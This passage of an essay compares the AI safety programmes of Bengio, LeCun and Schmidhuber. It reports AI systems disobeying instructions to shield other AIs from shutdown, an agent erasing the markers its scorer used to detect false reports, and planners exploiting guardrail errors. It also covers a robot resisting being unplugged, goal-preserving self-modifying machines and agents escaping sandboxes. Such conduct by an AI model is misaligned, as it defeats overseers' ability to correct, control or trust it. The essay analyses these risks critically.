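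He had met that last argument before. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under control, and understood the case without changing course. One fair objection, then, is that the same research programme left him unworried for years. His timeline explains much of the difference, because he used the same measure before and after ChatGPT, and afterwards advanced AI seemed much closer. It can't explain everything, since people can also worry about distant disasters, and Bengio now partly attributes his earlier calm to motivated reasoning. His programme helps explain when he became alarmed more than why he thinks advanced AI would be dangerous.

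### An AI that explains what people say

Bengio's remedy draws much more on his own research. He and twelve colleagues proposed it, under the name Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. A later overview from LawZero divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

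Bengio thinks current systems pick up unwanted goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who want to stay alive and protect their friends. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and a system that is good at earning rewards has reason to adopt instrumental subgoals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he recalled showing a room of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." As evidence that imitation is also a source of unwanted goals, he pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. It is hard to see what the systems gained, but people often disobey instructions to protect others.

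The central part of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

The training data would come from much the same text that LLMs learn from. Software would label measurements, proofs and the output of programs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims, with the speaker and date where possible. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data would record as fact only that the website said so. Whereas an LLM learns to continue the website's text, the Predictor must estimate how likely it is that the Earth is flat and look for other explanations for the claim, such as a group of people who share a false belief.

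*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system using terms from Bengio's earlier work. System 1 is a single pass through the network. In system 2, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and averages over the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might sketch a proof. If the Predictor gives each step a high probability, it can assign the conjecture a higher probability than it would from a single pass.

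The strictest rule is that developers may reward the Predictor during training only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and his colleagues call this consequence invariance. LawZero illustrates the problem this rule addresses with a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result correctly, and can do so by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for question-answering AI had a similar weakness, because people assumed that developers would reward the system for good predictions in the future. Such a system might lie to get more computing power, or get rid of people because they are hard to predict.

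Most of the technical ideas in Bengio's proposal for safe AI were part of his research programme before he became alarmed, but the absence of goals was new. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says that his research had long taken human intelligence as its model, including the capacity for agency, and asks whether that is still wise. A forecaster in 2022 might have guessed that any safe AI from Bengio would reason explicitly and weigh many hypotheses, but would probably have expected it to act as well.

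### Averaging and caution

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, a Bayesian predictor averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to do something. One hypothesis, with a weight of 0.95, gives a 0.001 chance of harm. Another, with a weight of 0.05, gives a 0.4 chance. The average is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021

If the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 0.05 chance of harm, it allows this one. But the second hypothesis has a one in twenty chance of being right, and if it is, the real risk is eight times the limit.

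Bengio and colleagues described a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). It judges an action by the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible. Here that hypothesis gives 0.4, so the guardrail blocks the action. It is difficult to decide what counts as plausible. One can invent a hypothesis on which almost any action leads to disaster, and a guardrail that counted all such hypotheses as plausible would block almost everything.

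The 2026 design goes back to the average but compares it with the risk of harm if no answer is given. It withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by more than a set factor. If the chance of harm is 0.001 without the answer and 0.021 with it, the odds are about 21 times as high with the answer. A rule that allowed the odds only to double would block the answer, even though the chance of harm is only 0.021.

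In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work and a 30% chance that saying so will cause a harm on the designers' list, so the system declines to answer. The rule works best when not answering is safe. A doctor with a poisoned patient might need the same information, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate treatment.

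### The 2026 safety case

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical work behind the 2026 paper is the main reason for his recent optimism. The paper tries to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add more than an agreed amount of risk even with the guardrail in place.

The argument sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Among networks with random weights, some fraction of each band is dangerous. Let R be the largest of these fractions, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. Then, at every step of training,

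P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either in practice.

They argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 users, in conversations with 100 critical moments each. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

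The number is still misleading because the Predictor's mistakes may not be independent. Neural networks, including Bengio's 2003 network, generalise because one learned feature affects many answers. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless might make the same mistake at all 10,000 moments, and the chance of that could be nearer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper requires training to include questions about safety, so a mistake this broad should raise the loss, and training should tend to correct it. That is a reasonable hope, but it is a much weaker argument than the improbability of 10,000 independent mistakes.

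Bengio's intuition about random networks has a similar problem. He told 80,000 Hours that not much evil can come from a network with random weights, which is true of a typical one. But the bands with low loss contain only the rare random networks that happen to be about as accurate as trained ones, and it is much harder to say what those would do.

The theorem covers only misalignment that arises in the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile inputs and any agent built on top of the Predictor. Its standard is the ideal posterior, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal.

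Researchers could test the argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues leave such tests to future work. Bengio wants to begin by training models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch, and also to fine-tune larger existing models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability.

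The experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of open models as they processed a text, either switching off part of it or adding noise, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models often answered perfectly. Some developers switch off activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and change its behaviour. The result is a reason to worry about current systems, but not evidence that Scientist AI works. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

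### Turning a predictor into an agent

A very short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. It lists the available actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, a user might not need the program, because someone who asks how to cure cancer could receive a plan that includes building an agent to do it.

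Bengio accepts that a predictor can become an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the non-agentic side of his proposal, and that the stage after the guardrail is to build an agent from the Predictor on purpose.

An agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans will get ten through on average. Bengio proposes using one network as both the agent and the guardrail. It would estimate how reliable its own answers are and be trained not to favour actions whose risk it can't judge well. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes such agents as a subject of current research.

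"AI without goals" therefore accurately describes the Predictor, but not the most useful systems that people would build with it. Those systems would have goals written in code that others could inspect, which is better than having goals hidden among billions of weights. Inspectable code does not help if the person writing it wants something terrible or removes the guardrail. Bengio recognises this, and his research has changed what he worries about. Because he now sees a way to avoid losing control of AI by accident, he thinks it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize lasting power.

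### Competing with agents

Companies make money from AI that does things, so a system that only estimates probabilities seems unlikely to compete well. Bengio's short-term plan is to avoid that competition by selling the system to agent developers as a safeguard. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that looked too dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) supports this use but argues that the Predictor would still need independent verification and operational controls.

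Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that training a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, and Bengio agreed. A guardrail that specialised in predicting harm could be smaller, but a more capable agent might then evade it.

Scientist AI may also learn less effectively than an agent. According to the online critique, an agent can seek out the information it needs, which tends to work better than waiting for data. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would teach, so a separate program could choose experiments and submit them to the guardrail. This seems workable, but the program would be another agent. Bengio also expects explicit reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than current models, which is one of the claims that most need testing.

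The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, which Bengio says LawZero could not afford for an agent on the scale of the leading models. A company, a government or a large donor would have to pay. Time may be a bigger problem than cost. Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, given how fast the leading models are improving. In an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He added that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

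## LeCun: world models and planning within fixed limits

LeCun wants to build an agent that pursues goals in the world, which Bengio's Predictor does not do. He thinks it can be safe because engineers will write its goals and training will not be able to change them.

LeCun's programme starts from how quickly people and animals learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system needs enormous numbers of examples and trials. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) suggests that the teenager already has a world model, learned since infancy and mostly by watching. This model lets the teenager predict, without trying it, what will happen if a car takes a bend too fast. LeCun wants machines to learn such a model from video.

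### Scoring answers with energy

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because there are few enough words to list. No computer can do this for video frames, because even a small greyscale picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Engineers could make the network output a single next picture instead, but training would then push it towards the average of all the pictures that might come next, which is a blur.

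An energy-based model only has to judge whether two things fit together. It takes what the system has observed, x, and a possible answer, y, and computes a number E(x, y), the energy, which is low when they fit. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, give the example of snow and slow driving, a pair that should have low energy. To answer a question, the system searches for the best y:

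answer = the y with the lowest E(x, y)

Suppose the model has learned the energy E(x, y) = (y² − x)². If x is 4, then 2 and −2 both have an energy of 0, so both are good answers. A network trained to give one answer with the smallest average squared error would answer 0, which has an energy of 16. Similarly, a car at a fork in the road can go left or right, but the average of the two takes it off the road.

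Hinton's Boltzmann machine is an energy-based model too. Hinton turned its energies into probabilities, which in principle requires a sum over every possible pattern. This is one reason it was so slow. LeCun doesn't use the probabilities. He also doubts that a model can learn by raising the energy of wrong answers one at a time, because there may be too many of them. If ten wrong answers were enough to cover one dimension, two dimensions would need 100 and twenty would need 10²⁰. He prefers methods that limit how much of the space can have low energy.

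### Predicting without the details

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a way to predict the useful parts of a scene without predicting every detail. A driver, for example, needs to know where the other cars will be in two seconds, but not where every leaf on the roadside trees will be.

One network, called an encoder, turns the video so far into a list of numbers. Another encoder does the same for what comes next. A third network predicts the second list from the first, and the energy is the distance between its prediction and the actual list. Since the encoders also learn, they can drop unpredictable details. An extra variable represents what the video so far doesn't determine, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right.

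If both encoders produce the same list for every video, the distance is always zero and the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. One remedy, which Dawid and LeCun describe, adds a penalty when the numbers in the list hardly vary between examples, and another when they duplicate one another.

LeCun proposes stacking several of these systems, so that the lower ones predict the next moment in detail and the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Similarly, someone planning a trip to Paris thinks about trains and flights first, and thinks about which way to turn out of the front door only when leaving.

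The best test of the idea so far is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system used its world model to predict the results of possible actions and chose the ones whose predicted result was closest to the picture. Robot arms in two laboratories could pick up objects and put them down this way, although none of the recordings came from those laboratories. This is good evidence that a machine can plan with a model it learned mostly by watching, though moving a cup across a table is a simple task.

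Later work has made the training simpler. In November 2025, Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, which prevents collapse by pushing the lists of numbers towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. In March 2026, Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues used the same method in LeWorldModel, a world model with about 15 million weights that one graphics processor can train in a few hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that AMI Labs is building its world models for industry.

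### The 2022 agent

A world model only predicts. In the 2022 paper, LeCun adds the other parts that an agent would need:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort.
- An actor proposes actions.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
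- A configurator prepares the other parts for the task at hand.

The cost module has two halves. Engineers write the intrinsic cost in advance, and training cannot alter it. LeCun suggests terms for a low battery, extreme heat and the pain of nearby people, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The other half, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so that the agent need not simulate everything far ahead. The total cost of a state s is

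C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where the ICs are the fixed costs, the TCs are the learned ones, and the u's and v's are weights.

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then adjusts the sequence repeatedly until it finds one with a low total cost. The agent carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, but they usually wrote the world model themselves, whereas LeCun's agent would learn it.

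Planning is slow, so the agent also has a fast mode. It trains a simpler network to imitate the planner's choices, which can then act immediately, the way an experienced driver brakes without thinking. LeCun compares the two modes to Kahneman's system 1 and system 2, as Bengio did with his own designs.

This programme gives LeCun two reasons not to worry. He thinks LLMs, which lack most of these parts, will never reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks a machine with all the parts can have guardrails it cannot escape.

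### Errors that add up

Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that most machine-learning systems cannot reason or plan, and that LLMs give only an illusion of reasoning because everything they know comes from text. LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs, though, is about arithmetic. An LLM writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and each token depends on the ones before. If every step has the same chance e of a mistake, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance that n steps all go right is

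(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a sequence of 100 steps is error-free about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sequence of 1,000 steps is error-free about four times in 100,000.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that the errors are independent and equally serious. Most tokens could be different without harming the answer, but a few matter a great deal. If only ten of the 100 steps are critical, the chance of success is about 90%. It is also about 90% if all 100 matter but the model corrects nine out of ten mistakes.

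But dependence between errors can also make later errors more likely, because a model's earlier mistakes stay in its input. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this effect. The chance of error at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the chance at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the chance at the hundredth step is about 7%. The formula is only a sketch, and nobody has fitted it to data.

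Experiments give LeCun some support. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that models' average accuracy on arithmetic procedures was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5, and that the models rarely corrected themselves along the way.

AI agents' results on the longer tasks that people give them are evidence against LeCun's view. By METR's measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model in March 2025 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

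This is consistent with LeCun's formula but not with his conclusion. If a model fails at a constant rate, a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task implies a 50% chance of failure per hour, while the same chance of completing a 27-hour task implies about 2.5% per hour. The chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, but the error rate has dropped about twentyfold in twenty months. The formula implies a ceiling on what LLMs can do only if something stops the error rate from falling further.

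These figures are rough, partly because the two sets of tasks differ. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The rate of doubling changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

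The models' success also depends on the kind of task. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, models that check their own reasoning without outside help don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. A coding agent gets outside help whenever a test it runs fails. Agents get less of this feedback when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LeCun's argument therefore seems most plausible for long tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake.

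LeCun now makes an exception to his argument for the tasks where it has failed most clearly. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. The software exception matters a lot for risk because AI companies can use AI's coding ability to improve AI. Newsroom America mentions an earlier METR study that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

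In June 2023, LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that LLMs of the type then in use would disappear within five years because systems that could plan and that people could steer would replace them. More than three years later, the leading systems are still LLMs, although developers have added a great deal of training in reasoning and tool use.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, his argument shows only that the danger is further off. He is trying to build their successors, which would plan, act on the world and create their own subgoals, the last of these being the ability that worried Hinton. His long-term case for safety therefore has to rest on the guardrails.

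### Guardrail costs

LeCun's agent chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. He argues that if one of the fixed costs is very high whenever a person gets hurt, the agent will avoid plans that hurt people, however useful they would otherwise be. He considers this much safer than an LLM. Developers can train an LLM to give fewer dangerous answers, but it doesn't compare each answer with a fixed objective. He told The Hub that LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe", but he sounded less severe in Seoul, where he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.

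A small example shows what a guardrail cost can do. Suppose an agent has two plans. The honest plan has a task cost of 5. A shortcut has a task cost of only 1, but the guardrail gives it a penalty of 3, which the planner multiplies by a weight w. The totals are

honest plan: 5
shortcut: 1 + 3w

The agent takes the shortcut if w is below 4/3. For example, the shortcut's cost is 4 when w is 1, so the agent takes it, but 7 when w is 2, so the agent chooses the honest plan. So far the example supports LeCun's view, since engineers can choose a large w or forbid any plan that incurs a penalty.

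But if the guardrail only half detects the harm and gives the shortcut a penalty of 0.3, the weight has to be above 13.3. If the guardrail doesn't detect the harm at all, the penalty is 0, the shortcut's total cost is 1, and the planner chooses it at any weight. Forbidding every plan that has a penalty doesn't help either, because this plan has none. The same thing happens if the guardrail is perfect but the world model fails to predict the harm, because the guardrail can only score predicted states.

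Very large weights also magnify the guardrail's false alarms. If the guardrail gives the honest plan a penalty of 0.1, a weight of 100 raises the plan's cost from 5 to 15, and the agent may prefer to do nothing.

The guardrails in the 2022 design are less fixed than they sound. Training can't change the intrinsic costs, but the configurator sets their weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator set w to 1, the agent would choose the shortcut even though the guardrail itself hadn't changed. This looks easy to fix by preventing the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights.

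Guardrails are harder to enforce in the fast mode, where a network picks the action directly, without using the world model or the costs. The network has learned to imitate a planner that obeyed the guardrails, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitation may be poor, and no guardrail would stop the action. Engineers could make the agent check each action first, but this would lose some of the speed that the fast mode is meant to provide.

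### The wish to dominate

LeCun also expects the guardrails to have little to prevent, because he sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want power. He has made this argument since a public debate in 2019. He told The Hub that people care about dominance because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which live differently, have no such desire. He also argues that even among people, those who want to lead are generally not the smartest.

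LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are separate, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on ambition. LeCun suggests giving a robot a cost for low energy reserves. If the robot predicted that someone was about to unplug its charger, the same search it uses to plan a route across a room would favour plans in which nobody reaches the plug, because those plans have a lower cost.

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, developed this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023). He points out that LeCun's list of possible costs includes hunger, pain and curiosity, and that each would give the agent a reason to seek control over its situation. LeCun could remove hunger and pain, but the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a harmless goal such as designing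 a better solar cell would give it a reason to seek control.

LeCun's list also contains costs that should make the agent kind, such as one that makes people's pain unpleasant to it. LeCun describes these costs in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess what code would implement them. In his version, people rate video from a robot for things like whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it as a fixed cost.

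An agent could then score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. In a milder example, the agent discovers that certain odd textures in a film make the network give a high happiness rating, so it makes such films and watches them repeatedly. Both shortcuts have a penalty of 0. The agent is likely to find them because a planner that searches for the lowest cost is in effect searching for the network's mistakes, just as an agent might find the flaws in Bengio's guardrail. The critic has a similar weakness, because it has to estimate the cost of situations unlike any in its experience, and the planner will favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

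One commenter replied that LeCun's cost module would read the agent's own description of the world, not raw video. This might make some mistakes less likely, but Byrnes noticed that it also creates a new problem, because the description changes as the agent learns while the fixed cost stays the same. Suppose the seventh number in the description is high when a person is in pain, and engineers write a guardrail based on that number. After another month of learning, the number may mean something else.

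A commenter suggested slowing the learning so that people could keep track of it, perhaps so much that the world model barely changed in five years. That would be safer, but it would lose much of the advantage of a machine that learns. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture itself.

Byrnes thinks a suitable set of costs probably exists, because human brains have something like fixed costs and people are sometimes kind. He objects to treating the choice of costs as a detail to fill in later, and would stop the rest of the programme until someone had solved that problem.

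Byrnes also says that he and LeCun share many assumptions about what advanced AI will look like, but he expected an agent built to LeCun's 2022 design to try to escape human control. A forecaster who read the 2022 paper could have predicted LeCun's confidence in built-in goals, because LeCun says there that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The two men disagree about whether writing good costs would be routine engineering or an unsolved problem, and the forecaster could not have learned which from the design.

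LeCun thinks making AI safe is an engineering problem. He told The Hub in June 2023 that he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He compares AI to jet engines and says the field is still at the equivalent of 1930. He expects researchers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) where they can turn them off, and improve them step by step. He thinks that if no safe version were possible, people would give up, as they did on nuclear-powered cars. In Seoul he said that AI would improve gradually and that, with proper standards, developing it would be safer than building jets. He blames the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, on badly designed sandboxes.

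Gradual testing would catch many of the failures that Byrnes describes. Engineers would notice a robot that spends its days watching strange films, and could correct its cost functions before building a cleverer one. Gradual testing is weaker against mistakes that only a cleverer planner can find. Suppose one plan in 100,000 wrongly passes the guardrail. A planner that considers 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, so testing will probably miss the problem. A later version that considers a million plans will find about ten.

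## Schmidhuber: self-improving programs and artificial curiosity

Unlike LeCun, who wants an agent whose most basic cost functions never change, Schmidhuber has spent his career on programs that can change any part of themselves, including the part that does the learning. As a boy he wanted to solve the riddles of the universe and thought he would have to become a physicist. In a 2018 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he recalled realising that he could do something grander by building a machine that learned to be a much better physicist than he could ever be. Such a machine would need a way to get smarter and an incentive to find things out, and Schmidhuber has worked on both.

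### Learning to learn

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis was about programs that learn how to learn. He wanted a program to inspect the rule by which it learns, change it and check whether the change helped, and then to improve the way it makes such changes. A network trained on 100 collections of images can usually learn another quickly if engineers retrain only its last layer, but he doesn't count this as learning to learn, because the rule that adjusts the weights stays the same.

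A program that edits its own learning rule can also ruin it. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group used the success-story algorithm as a safeguard. It periodically undoes any change that was not followed by faster rewards. If a program earned 2 points an hour before a change and has earned 1.5 points an hour since, the algorithm restores the old version. The program can evaluate a change this way only after running with it for a while, and a run of luck can make a bad change look good.

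### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that a program should prove a change to its own code is good before making it. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which defines what the machine is trying to achieve. A typical one is

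u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

which is the expected total of the machine's rewards, r, from the present moment t to the end of its life, T. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving everything as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program can replace anything in the old one, including the proof searcher.

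Leaving everything as it is would include searching for longer and perhaps finding something better, so a valid proof shows that the switch is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. If it spends the time working out the perfect route, it will go hungry, so it can prove that it should set off now with a rough plan.

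Another of his examples matters more for AI risk. Suppose a machine earns 1 point a year and has 100 years left, so it will earn 100 points if it changes nothing. If it instead spends 10 years building hardware that lets it earn 1.5 points a year, it will earn 135 points in the remaining 90. Schmidhuber writes that it might build this hardware "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment."

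Five years before Omohundro's paper, Schmidhuber described a machine that would gather resources without being told to. He noted that it would also consider ways to extend its life, since a longer life can bring more reward. It would protect its goals too. Suppose a machine that earns points by proving theorems expects to earn 50, and considers a rewrite that would award it a million points for doing nothing. Its present utility function gives that rewrite a value of 0, so it will never find a proof that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber presents this as reassurance that the machine will not cheat. But someone who had given it the wrong goal would find it just as hard to get the machine to adopt a better one.

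The Gödel machine can't use an improvement to its own code unless it can prove that the change will help. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. This seems wrong, since people often improve things by trying them out, as researchers did when they built chatbots using backpropagation without a proof that it would work.

### Universal AI

Marcus Hutter developed universal AI in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano in the early 2000s. Universal AI is the mathematical theory of an agent that would act optimally in any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power.

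Hutter's agent, AIXI, considers every program that might be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI discards programs whose predictions don't match what it observes, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the remaining programs. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

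AIXI considers infinitely many programs, so nobody can run it. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length, but with a limit of 100 bits it might still have to run about 10³⁰ of them at every step.

For well-defined problems, Marcus Hutter found a method that is almost as fast as the fastest method anyone could prove correct, apart from a fixed start-up time. Schmidhuber puts such start-up times at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. If the best way to find the shortest route through n cities took n⁵ steps, finding the route would take longer than the start-up only with more than 10²⁰⁰ cities. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, Schmidhuber wrote that the only reason not to give up computer science was that many real problems are so small that the start-up time still matters.

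### Tests instead of proofs

Two systems from 2025 keep the Gödel machine's name but replace its proofs with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine*, from a group outside Schmidhuber's laboratory, starts with one coding agent built on an LLM. In each round, the system picks some agents from an archive, has them rewrite their own code, and tests the new agents on programming tasks. It keeps every new agent that can still program, even a mediocre one, because its descendants may be better. Only the software around the LLM changes. Over many rounds, the best agent's score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

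The rules for choosing agents from the archive stay fixed, so the system can't improve every part of itself as a Gödel machine could. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can also edit their procedure for making improvements.

Schmidhuber and colleagues at KAUST built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. If agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%, the system prioritises developing B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the group proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true descendant-based score would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system must estimate these scores from a limited number of tests.

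The change from proof to testing made self-improvement practical but removed the guarantee. If a rewrite causes a serious failure in one task out of 1,000, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Agents can also learn to pass the test without doing what it measures. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they falsely reported having used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

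### Curiosity as compression

A self-improving machine still needs something to do when nobody gives it a task. In 1990 Schmidhuber built systems with a world model and a controller that chose actions. (LeCun's agent has a similar division.) He rewarded the controller for reaching situations that the model predicted badly, so that the model would learn from them.

A controller rewarded for prediction errors could watch a screen of random noise forever, because the noise is always unpredictable. From 1991 Schmidhuber rewarded improvements in prediction instead.

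Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses the idea in terms of storage. A program does not need to store what it can predict. A video of falling apples takes up a lot of space, but a program that has learned how things fall can work out much of each frame from the ones before. The curiosity reward is the number of bits that learning saves:

reward = C(old) − C(new)

where C(old) is the length of the compressed record before the program learned something, and C(new) is its length afterwards. If a record shrinks from 1,000 bits to 940, the reward is 60. A record of pure noise takes 1,000 bits before and after, so the reward is 0. A pattern that the program has fully learned might take 50 bits before and after, so that reward is also 0. The old and new versions have to compress the same record, or the agent would lose reward just because it had observed more.

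The agent adds this reward to any external reward and chooses the experiments it expects to learn most from. Schmidhuber thinks much the same drive explains why babies play with toys and why people enjoy music and jokes. He calls an unusually large saving a discovery, as when Newton's law of gravity made a huge number of observations predictable.

Schmidhuber thinks a universal AI would find out for itself when curiosity was useful, and that building curiosity in mainly saves computing time. He also says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat," a proverb about harm to the curious animal rather than to whatever it investigates.

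### Forecasts from 2011 to 2025

The 2011 interview was part of a series in which a blogger emailed AI researchers about risk. When the blogger asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought there was a high chance that, within the next few decades, an AI at or below human level would improve itself to far above human level in hours or days. His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed close to achieving this.

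The blogger also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building general AI. Schmidhuber replied by quoting one of his papers, which says that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed." He predicted that once somebody published working code for a self-improving AI, many people would give it their own goals, some of which would conflict with humanity's. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiplied, and the survivors would then decide which values count as good.

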